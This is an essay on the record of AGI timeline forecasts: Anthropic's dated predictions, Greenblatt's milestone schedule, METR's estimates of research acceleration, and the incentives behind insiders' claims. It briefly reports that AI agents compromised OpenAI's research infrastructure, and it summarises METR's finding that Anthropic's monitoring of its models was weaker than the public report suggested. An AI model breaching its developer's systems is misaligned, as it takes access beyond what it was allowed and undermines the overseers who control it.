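| Statement | Earliest date for powerful AI | Distance at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: "as early as 2026" | January to December 2026 | 15 to 26 months |
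| March 2025: "late 2026" | About October 2026 | 19 months |
| January 2026: "as little as 1–2 years" | January 2027 | 12 months |
| June 2026: "a year or two longer" | June 2027 | 12 months |

The first and last statements were 20 months apart. If "as early as 2026" meant January 2026, the earliest date moved by 17 months in that time, or 0.85 months per month. If it meant December, the date moved by 6 months, or 0.3 per month. The company was more specific in March 2025, and from then the date moved by about 8 months in 15, or just over half a month per month.

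The complaint is therefore partly right. The time left until Anthropic's predicted date has shrunk, but by less than the time that has passed. Amodei presents the January 2026 estimate as a repeat of the one in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The predicted date was about as far away in both, but the second estimate came fifteen months after the first, so its date was later.

Amodei's wording also became more confident, even as his earliest date moved later. In October 2024 he said powerful AI "could" come by the date given. In June 2026 he thought it "likely" within a year or two if scaling laws held, that is, if models kept getting predictably more capable as developers used more computing power.

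A forecaster can keep pushing back the "earliest date" for AGI without being wrong. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a constant 1 percent chance of arriving in any given month. The point at which the total chance reaches 10 percent is then always about ten and a half months away, so this person could say "as early as next year" every year and be consistent. But their median would be almost six years away, so they could never say "we expect it within two years". A forecast that AGI is expected by a certain date can't slip for long without being wrong, so Anthropic's blog post is a much better test than Amodei's essays.

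### How Greenblatt made the forecast testable

Greenblatt thought Anthropic deserved some credit for making a prediction at all but wished it had been more precise, so he tried to work out what powerful AI would have to be able to do. It would have to fully or almost fully automate AI research, so that progress without people would be at least about as fast as progress with them. In most scientific fields, it would have to be able to do nearly all the research work that can be done remotely at any one company or laboratory. It would also have to be able to do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies to take on perhaps a quarter of all such work in the United States if regulators allowed it.

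Greenblatt would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these things by the start of July 2027. This deadline is generous, since "early 2027" more naturally means the first few months of the year. He expects automated AI research to be the easiest part to judge, at least for people inside the labs. Powerful AI wouldn't have to be on sale, because Anthropic predicted only that it would exist. Many possible outcomes would make the prediction neither clearly true nor clearly false. If AI could run a lab's research by July 2027 but couldn't do most office jobs, for example, Anthropic would have been partly right, and people would certainly argue about how much.

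In November 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent, but he thought it plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

His main reason was that progress would have had to be much faster than the trend. METR's time horizons had been growing exponentially for years, and continuing the trend gave about 16 hours at a 50 percent success rate by the end of 2026, or 3 hours at 80 percent. He expected models to do worse on ordinary engineering work inside a lab, which is messier than test tasks. He also expected the last few missing skills to take a long time, since AI has often needed more than a year to get from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. Even making every engineer effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70 percent, because progress also depends on other things.

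Greenblatt took one objection quite seriously. In eighteen months, models had gone from barely being able to work as software agents to being fairly good at it, and someone who had watched that happen might reasonably trust their sense of the pace over a trend line fitted to a few years of data. This made him less confident, and he gave a 15 percent chance that engineers at some lab would be effectively more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

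Anthropic had published no predictions for the months in between, so Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 by adapting the timeline of *AI 2027*, a scenario by independent forecasters in which comparable systems exist in September 2027. He judged that the real world in October 2025 had reached about June 2025 in the scenario. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into 17 months of real time, so he shortened every step to match.

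| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI usually completes inside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (starting point) | 1.3 times | Tasks that take an engineer about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Much higher | Virtually all research engineering |
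| February 2027 | Much higher | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Much higher | Powerful AI |

A fivefold speed-up means AI is as valuable to the company as having all its engineers think, type and talk five times faster when doing engineering work. Greenblatt's own median forecast was that December 2026 would look roughly like what this schedule projected for March 2026.

The schedule is Greenblatt's reconstruction, and Anthropic never endorsed it. A lab could miss every step in the schedule and still build powerful AI on time if it had a sudden breakthrough.

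### The milestones against what happened in 2026

In March 2026, AI progress was surprisingly close to the aggressive schedule. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, at about 12 hours. As a rule of thumb, Greenblatt halved METR's figures to allow for the messier work inside a lab, which gives 6 hours, a little short of the full day in the schedule.

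A LessWrong post by wunan drew attention to figures in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report Anthropic released with the model in November 2025. Heavy users among Anthropic's staff reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of over 3. Taken at face value, this was already ahead of the 1.8 times that Greenblatt's schedule gave for the following March. But several people in the discussion doubted the figures, partly because METR had earlier found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

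Greenblatt raised his forecast in early 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering). He now put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15. He had most underestimated models on large projects where they can easily check their own work. He thought models could already succeed half the time at software tasks of this kind that needed few new ideas and would take a person between a month and several years. He had expected their time horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, but it now looked more like 20 times as long.

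A model can write its own tests and keep fixing its program until it passes them, so a bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt gave models two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. With occasional guidance from him, they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work, though the code quality was poor. On a hard problem in AI research, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

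The June milestone is harder to judge. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). That is compatible with the schedule's "almost 3 times", because the schedule refers to engineers, while Anthropic was describing its research as a whole, which speeds up much less than the engineering does.

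The schedule called for AI to complete most engineering tasks that take many months by September, but the models were far behind. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Halving a 40-hour week to account for lab conditions gives 20 hours. Three months of work is about 500 hours, so on this measure the models were short by a factor of about 25.

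The gap is much too large to be explained by measurement error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizon estimates were less certain, and a plausible systematic error would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Even an error that large would leave the September milestone a long way off.

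Even half of METR's figures may overstate what the models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths estimated from the tests were 33 times those that models managed inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. The models also did badly on the work in METR's update that calls for judgement. METR's staff saw no use in any of the new AI evaluations the models designed, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

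Still, progress was well ahead of what Greenblatt had expected. The trend he relied on pointed to 16 hours on METR's tests by the end of 2026, but models had reached about 40 hours by November. In another 2025 forecast, included in jessicata's list, he expected a horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028. At the current doubling time, models will reach that in the spring of 2027.

The speed-up may even have passed the September milestone. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen staff and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)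 gives the estimate as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

If AI doubles the pace of progress overall, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more computing power for training. If the growth in computing power hasn't sped up, better algorithms must be arriving 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

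rate of discovery ∝ *L*^½ × *C*^½

With *C* unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra estimates a speed-up for researchers of about 10 times, though she stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic staff informally put it at about 12 times.

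The schedule called for engineers to be about five times faster by September. Cotra's figure covers all research labour, while the schedule covers only engineering, but it is hard to see how researchers as a whole could be ten times faster while engineers were less than five times faster. Greenblatt's own rule of thumb from 2025, that making engineers ten times faster speeds up progress by about 70 percent, also fits METR's result fairly well.

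The estimate is weakly supported, however. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. At 1.4 times, Cotra's method would give a much smaller speed-up for researchers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, on which models perform best.

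A lab can apparently speed up its research a great deal with models that still can't do long, messy projects by themselves. This makes the milestones harder to use for predicting 2027, because Greenblatt had expected the speed-up and the length of tasks models can do to rise together. Anyone judging Anthropic's forecast by task length will conclude that it is failing, but the pace of research gives good reason to worry that it might be only slightly early. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

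The next step on the schedule was for AI to do virtually all of a lab's research engineering, and by early December no lab had reported this. Anthropic's prediction will probably fail, but its deadline is July 2027. Greenblatt wrote in advance that if progress matched the schedule through June 2026, in both speed-up and task length, he would raise his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6 percent to perhaps 15 percent.

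When July comes, the arrival of powerful AI should raise people's trust in Anthropic's dates much more than its absence should lower it. Suppose Anthropic's forecast meant a probability of 50 percent, which is Greenblatt's working assumption, and his own forecast was 6 percent. Powerful AI arriving on time would then be about eight times as likely on Anthropic's view as on his (0.50 ÷ 0.06). Its not arriving on time would be only about twice as likely on his view as on Anthropic's (0.94 ÷ 0.50).

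### Ninety percent of the code

The best-known prediction whose deadline has passed is about programming. In March 2025 Amodei said of AI writing 90 percent of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant by September 2025 at the latest. He added that AI might be writing essentially all code in twelve months, by March 2026.

By September, AI wasn't writing 90 percent of the world's code, and probably not 90 percent of Anthropic's either. Greenblatt thought AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to its shared codebase, and a larger share of throwaway scripts. jessicata scored the prediction as "False in the relevant sense". But Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

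They could disagree because Amodei never said which code he meant. If every computer-generated line counts, a short script that prints millions of useless lines could make the prediction true. jessicata preferred to count code that engineers at particular large companies had accepted into their products, and expected that AI's share of that code was below 90 percent. A reader who checked the transcript pointed out that Amodei had been talking about jobs and so probably meant economically useful code.

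Even the choice of company is debatable. Judging Amodei's forecast by Anthropic alone seems generous, since its staff have a strong reason to use their own product. But the same reader suspected that AI's share of the code would be higher at firms that write a lot of routine software than at a lab doing something new.

The share of code written by AI did keep rising. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that models were now "writing most of the code at major AI companies". Four years earlier, they could barely write a coherent line. His statement is still weaker than his forecast for September 2025, because "most" could mean 60 percent and the major AI companies are a small part of the software industry. By his own account, then, AI was not writing essentially all the code three months after his second deadline. The forecast was right about the direction but too early, probably by a year or more for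 the industry as a whole.

Even if the forecast had been correct, it would have been weak evidence of how close AGI was. Suppose, hypothetically, that an engineer spends 40 percent of the week writing code, AI starts writing 90 percent of that code, and checking the AI's code takes half as long as writing it would have. The engineer still spends 60 percent of the old week on other work, 4 percent writing the remaining code and 18 percent checking. The same work takes 82 percent of the time, so the engineer is only about 22 percent faster. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, Anthropic's staff reported similar speed-ups, of 20 to 40 percent, although AI was already writing a large share of their code.

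Total code output is also a misleading measure of productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become from the growth in the company's code in the second quarter of 2026, but others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. One participant in the discussion of Kwa's post described a workplace where easier coding let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

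### Other short-range predictions

Several short-term predictions from lab staff came true. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February, measured at METR's 50 percent success rate. At 80 percent, its time horizon was only a little over an hour, so it fell well short by that stricter standard. Mark Zuckerberg expected AI to write most of the code for Meta's own AI work within 12 to 18 months, which is probably right if Amodei's remark about major AI companies applies to Meta. OpenAI expected "very small discoveries" in 2026, and its models' results in mathematics alone went well beyond that.

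Musk's predictions have done worst. He said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which jessicata scored as mostly false, while cautioning that models are so uneven that the comparison is hard to make. In 2025 he moved the deadline to 2026 and made a stronger prediction, now certain that AI would outdo everyone at everything by then.

jessicata found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she scored had overestimated progress. Many came from people outside the labs. People who publish bold predictions about the next year mostly expect it to be dramatic, so the sample exaggerates how optimistic people were. She had also underestimated progress herself. In 2023 she guessed that models in 2025 would still fail at a fiddly word puzzle or something close to it, but they solved it.

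Predictions are easier to score when outsiders can measure the target, but the labs often choose targets that outsiders can't measure. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI had set the goal itself and also decided when it had met it. According to figures in its November post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, its agents finished a little under half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October. The announcement seems reasonable if an intern is someone who can do that, but much less reasonable if an intern is someone who learns on the job and needs less help by the end of the summer.

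Anthropic judged itself more cautiously when success would have meant passing a safety threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, reached when AI plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, which METR's evaluators read, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". By early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

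## What lab insiders know, and what may bias them

The leaders of the frontier labs have a mixed record of prediction, but their forecasts still deserve attention if they draw on evidence that nobody else has. Lab staff use models months before the public does, and they can look up how much of their company's research AI already does. But they also gain money and influence if others believe that AGI is close.

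### What only the labs can see

In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, posted the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, Miles Brundage wrote that the labs had "no secret insight" and that "the evidence is now all in the open". He thought outsiders found it harder to take in only because they didn't live with it every day. But he also asked readers to "please, please trust me" that the chief executives' optimism wasn't hype. These two claims are in tension. If all the evidence is public, readers can weigh it themselves and have much less need to trust insiders, and a lab leader's predicted date is one more opinion about that evidence.

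OpenAI's November study, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined research tasks that the company's own staff had given to AI agents. It estimated that in October the agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at inference coding, which means writing the software that runs a finished model.

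OpenAI explained its methods for an earlier round of measurements in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. The published success rates left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which could make a large difference. Suppose the classifier can't tell how 40 out of 100 tasks turned out, and agents succeeded at 46 percent of the other 60. That is about 28 successes, but the total for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 28 to 68.

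Researchers chose the tasks from their ordinary work, so the sample is more realistic than a benchmark, but the mix of tasks can change. If staff learn which jobs agents do well and stop delegating the rest, the success rate rises even when the models haven't improved. OpenAI reported in September that its staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, so the success rate may understate how much the agents have improved. The agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

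Naam compared these private figures with the public ones and found that models manage much shorter tasks inside OpenAI than METR's tests suggest. Someone who knew only the public results would probably have overestimated how much of a lab's work AI could do alone.

Private evidence about the pace of research pointed towards faster progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before drew on models that the company hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise progress at the old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself.) Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

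The finding surprised well-informed outsiders. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz was surprised by their reaction, since people inside the labs had been loudly calling what they saw alarming. The insiders were right on this question, and many outsiders had discounted their views too heavily.

But the insiders' lead was small. Anthropic had already published an estimated acceleration of about 1.7 times, and adding the unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. Labs also release most of their models eventually, so what they know about current capabilities becomes public within months. That knowledge is most useful for predicting the next year and much less useful for predicting a date in 2032, which depends on whether progress hits obstacles that nobody has met yet.

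Private evidence can also count against the lab that holds it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read the fuller internal version for METR. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

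After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review concerned safety rather than timelines, but the same problem affects any lab estimate, because the lab decides which of its evidence outsiders see.

### What the labs gain from short timelines

Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, and investors will pay more for a share in a company if they expect it to build AGI soon. Karpf notes that Anthropic was promoting a possible market of $30 trillion ahead of its planned share sale. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company has since filed its registration document with the American securities regulator. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes about the dangers of AI, but is "not worried enough to delay going public".

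Short timelines also give the labs influence over regulation, because legislators in a hurry must rely on the companies' expertise. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 partly supports this worry. Mowshowitz judged the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He said it would have overridden so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing.

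Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues more broadly that talk of AGI mainly serves the people who finance it. Ordinary hype is short-lived and often ends in disappointment. Deep hype, as Belsunces Gonçalves calls it, is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future. Because that promise is nearly impossible to check now, it keeps attracting attention and investment.

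Vague promises are easier to sustain. When a technology could do almost anything, its promoters can recover from a failure by changing what they promise, which is harder when it has one narrow purpose, as insulin does. Venture capital suits this pattern because its investors look for companies that have no immediate profits but could grow enormously. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that hype creates "the illusion of a rapidly closing window of opportunity", which pushes investors to act before the chance disappears. People who warn of a closing window for AI governance put similar pressure on legislators.

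This account fits the looseness of the word "AGI" very well, but the labs' dates less well. A company that wanted to make promises nobody could check wouldn't have written "late 2026 or early 2027". Belsunces Gonçalves also doubts that AGI is technically feasible, which was easier in 2025 than after the mathematics results of 2026. More importantly, a motive for saying something doesn't make it false. Investors would promote AGI if it were thirty years away, and at least as eagerly if it were three. So the hype argument is reason to treat the promotion as weak evidence, but it can't show that AGI is distant.

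Lab employees' forecasts would be biased even if everyone were completely honest, because of who chooses to work at a lab. Suppose that 20 percent of AI researchers expect AGI within five years, that all researchers have seen the same evidence, and that those who expect AGI within five years are five times as likely as the others to take a job at a frontier lab. Multiplying the 20 believers in every 100 researchers by five gives a ratio of 100 believers to 80 others, so believers would make up about 56 percent of the researchers at the lab. A survey of them would find that most expected AGI within five years, although nobody had lied or learned anything new by joining.

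A lab whose leaders talk about AGI will attract more people who believe it is coming soon, whether they want to build it or are frightened of it. People who don't share that belief may also be more likely to leave, and those who do share it work with colleagues who agree with them.

Labs sometimes have a reason to understate their progress instead. If Anthropic had reported in August that AI had doubled the pace of its research, it would have crossed the threshold in its own safety policy and faced awkward questions about what to do next. It reported a smaller speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic may have been sincere. According to Brinsa, it wrote in the private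 version of the report that its estimate of a speed-up of just under two times was more likely to be too high than too low. Still, a lab's incentives depend on its audience, so investors have more reason to suspect exaggeration, while regulators may have more reason to suspect understatement.

### Misjudging one's own speed

Lab leaders may also be sincerely wrong about how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial of how AI affects software developers' speed, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they actually took 19 percent longer when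 they could use AI.

The trial is now out of date as a measurement of AI tools. In early 2026 METR reported newer data, which its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also discusses. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, although the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers by then disliked working without AI so much that they refused to take part or held back the tasks they most wanted its help with. Those are probably the tasks where AI saves the most time.

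The models have improved greatly since then, but the trial's finding about self-assessment is still useful. People who had just finished a piece of work misjudged AI's effect on it by about 40 percentage points and got the direction wrong. A lab that surveys its own staff about their productivity could have the same problem. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, considered the company's staff survey weak evidence about how much research had sped up.

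Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to explain exactly what the figure meant and why it believed it, and to say so if its survey mostly captured a general impression. It also suggested that a third party survey or interview staff instead. METR's later assessment, which used benchmark results and training data as well as interviews, better supports the claim that AI is speeding up research.

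### Signs that the warnings are sincere

The desire to raise money does not easily explain, on its own, some of the statements insiders make. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). A company that tells the public its product is becoming dangerous risks losing customers and invites regulation.

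Actions are better evidence than words because a company gives up more to act than to speak. On 20 July OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release.

But such measures may set a company back less than they seem to. In August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its new Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59 percent in a week, but about 85 percent of the lost computing power went to other models. Proposals to slow the whole industry would also set the leading company back less than slowing down alone, since companies would keep their relative positions. These statements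 and actions make pure salesmanship less likely, but they don't rule out self-interest.

People who leave the labs often give similar warnings. Brundage had recently left OpenAI when he wrote his post. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said it would let former staff keep their shares.) He later led the work on *AI 2027*, the scenario that Greenblatt adapted. His short timelines are hard to explain by a wish to raise OpenAI's share price. They could still reflect selection, because people who resign from the labs first joined through the same process that filled the labs with people who expected AGI soon. People who become well known for their warnings also have a reason to keep giving them.

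Insiders also disagree with one another. As Greenblatt noted, few people at Anthropic seemed to have timelines as short as Amodei's and Clark's, though many presumably owned shares in the company too. So financial interest doesn't determine what people there believe. But the disagreement also limits how much the private evidence can prove. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Full access doesn't settle how fast research is moving today, so it is unlikely to settle when AGI will arrive.

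### How far a lab estimate should move a listener

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these considerations. Suppose a listener starts with a 20 percent probability that AGI will arrive within three years, and then hears a lab leader say it's coming "soon". Let *p* be the starting probability, *a* the chance that this person would say "soon" if AGI really were that close, and *b* the chance that they would say it if it weren't. The listener's new probability should be

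*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If the speaker would say "soon" with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the probability that it is true once the speaker has said it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 percent. If the speaker would say "soon" with probability only 0.2 when it is false, the result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or about 53 percent. The table also shows what happens if the speaker declines to say "soon".

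| Chance of saying "soon" if true | Chance of saying "soon" if false | Listener's probability after "soon" | Listener's probability after anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 53% | 3% |

The two speakers are equally likely to say "soon" when it's true. They differ only in *b*, how likely they are to say it when it's false. Fundraising raises *b*, and so does the selection of people who already believe AGI is near. Penalties for being wrong lower it. Inside knowledge also lowers it, because a person who can see that progress has stalled is less likely to say AGI is coming soon.

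The calculation also shows that a speaker's bias should make listeners adjust their estimates less, but still in the direction of the claim. If the speaker is even slightly more likely to say "soon" when it's true than when it's false, the listener should end up above 20 percent. A sceptic who lowers their estimate whenever a chief executive predicts AGI is making a mistake. An admission of delay from a lab leader should lower the listener's estimate a lot, by more than two thirds even with the first speaker in the table.

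Agreement among lab leaders can mislead. Suppose a listener starts at 20 percent and hears five leaders say "soon", each of whom had a 0.9 probability of saying so if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. If their errors were independent, the listener should reach about 66 percent. But the leaders have read the same papers and hired from the same small group of people, and they compete for the same investors, so their errors aren't independent. If all five would make the same mistake together, the other four add no evidence, and the listener should stay at the 27 percent justified by hearing one. A listener can also count the evidence twice, since someone who has followed AI news for years may have got their 20 percent from lab leaders.

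The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has measured *b* for any real lab leader. A date that a chief executive gives without evidence probably justifies roughly the smaller adjustment, because chief executives have many reasons to give an early date whatever they see. A measurement of research speed that outsiders have checked justifies a larger one, though it is relevant to a narrower question.

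### What would make lab estimates checkable

One way to check insiders' claims is to let outsiders work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team has (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions.

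METR's two reviews of Anthropic in the autumn show why such terms matter. For the October review of misalignment, Anthropic could have redacted anything or blocked publication. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither, but they had only the internal report to work from. For the November assessment of research speed, METR saw much more, but Anthropic redacted heavily, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say when a conclusion depended on redacted material, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

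Critics doubt that evaluators can stay independent on these terms. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's funders pay them well, he argues, they will depend on the people they are checking, and if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

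In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks financial auditors with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and adds that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

METR is somewhat more financially independent of Anthropic than Karpf fears. Bot Mutiny reports that it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It has also published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic. The criticisms are most serious if people expect METR to stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, but an evaluator checking a forecast needs only access to the data and the freedom to publish what it finds. Social ties could still bias METR's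 judgement, and its staff may share the beliefs that lead people to join a lab. A second team with a more sceptical background would help counter those biases.

Evaluators also need measures that mean the same thing at every company. OpenAI reports how often agents complete its researchers' tasks, while Anthropic compares its recent progress with its past rate, and nobody can convert one figure into the other. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. In September OpenAI said governments should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

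It has borrowed one possible standard from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If every lab reported how often agents finished each kind of work without help, outsiders could see whether automation was spreading from writing code to choosing research directions, where agents have done very little so far. The reports would need to include tasks with unclear outcomes, and someone outside the company would need to check a sample of the judgements.

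Some of this information would help competitors, so labs may resist publishing it promptly. They could instead give it to governments in confidence, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena it from Anthropic. METR says Anthropic let it see predictions of how a future model would perform. An evaluator could keep such predictions secret until the model was released, then publish them with the results. After several models, outsiders would know whether the company tends to overestimate its progress, and by roughly how much.

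## Independent forecasts and their record

Most forecasters outside the labs are not selling shares in an AI company, and many publish predictions that anyone can check. Their predicted dates for AGI are still in the future, but by late 2026 enough of their shorter-range predictions had come due to show how well each method works.

### Predictions since 1950

People have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this against a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint for a range and the median answer for a survey. If someone had dated only superintelligence or some partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged.

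The predictions gave some support to the joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Just over a third put it 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, although gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern as the rest. There was little support for another joke, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

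The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. They took it to record whether people were experts, when it recorded how people reached their predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but they suggest the same selection effect as at the labs.

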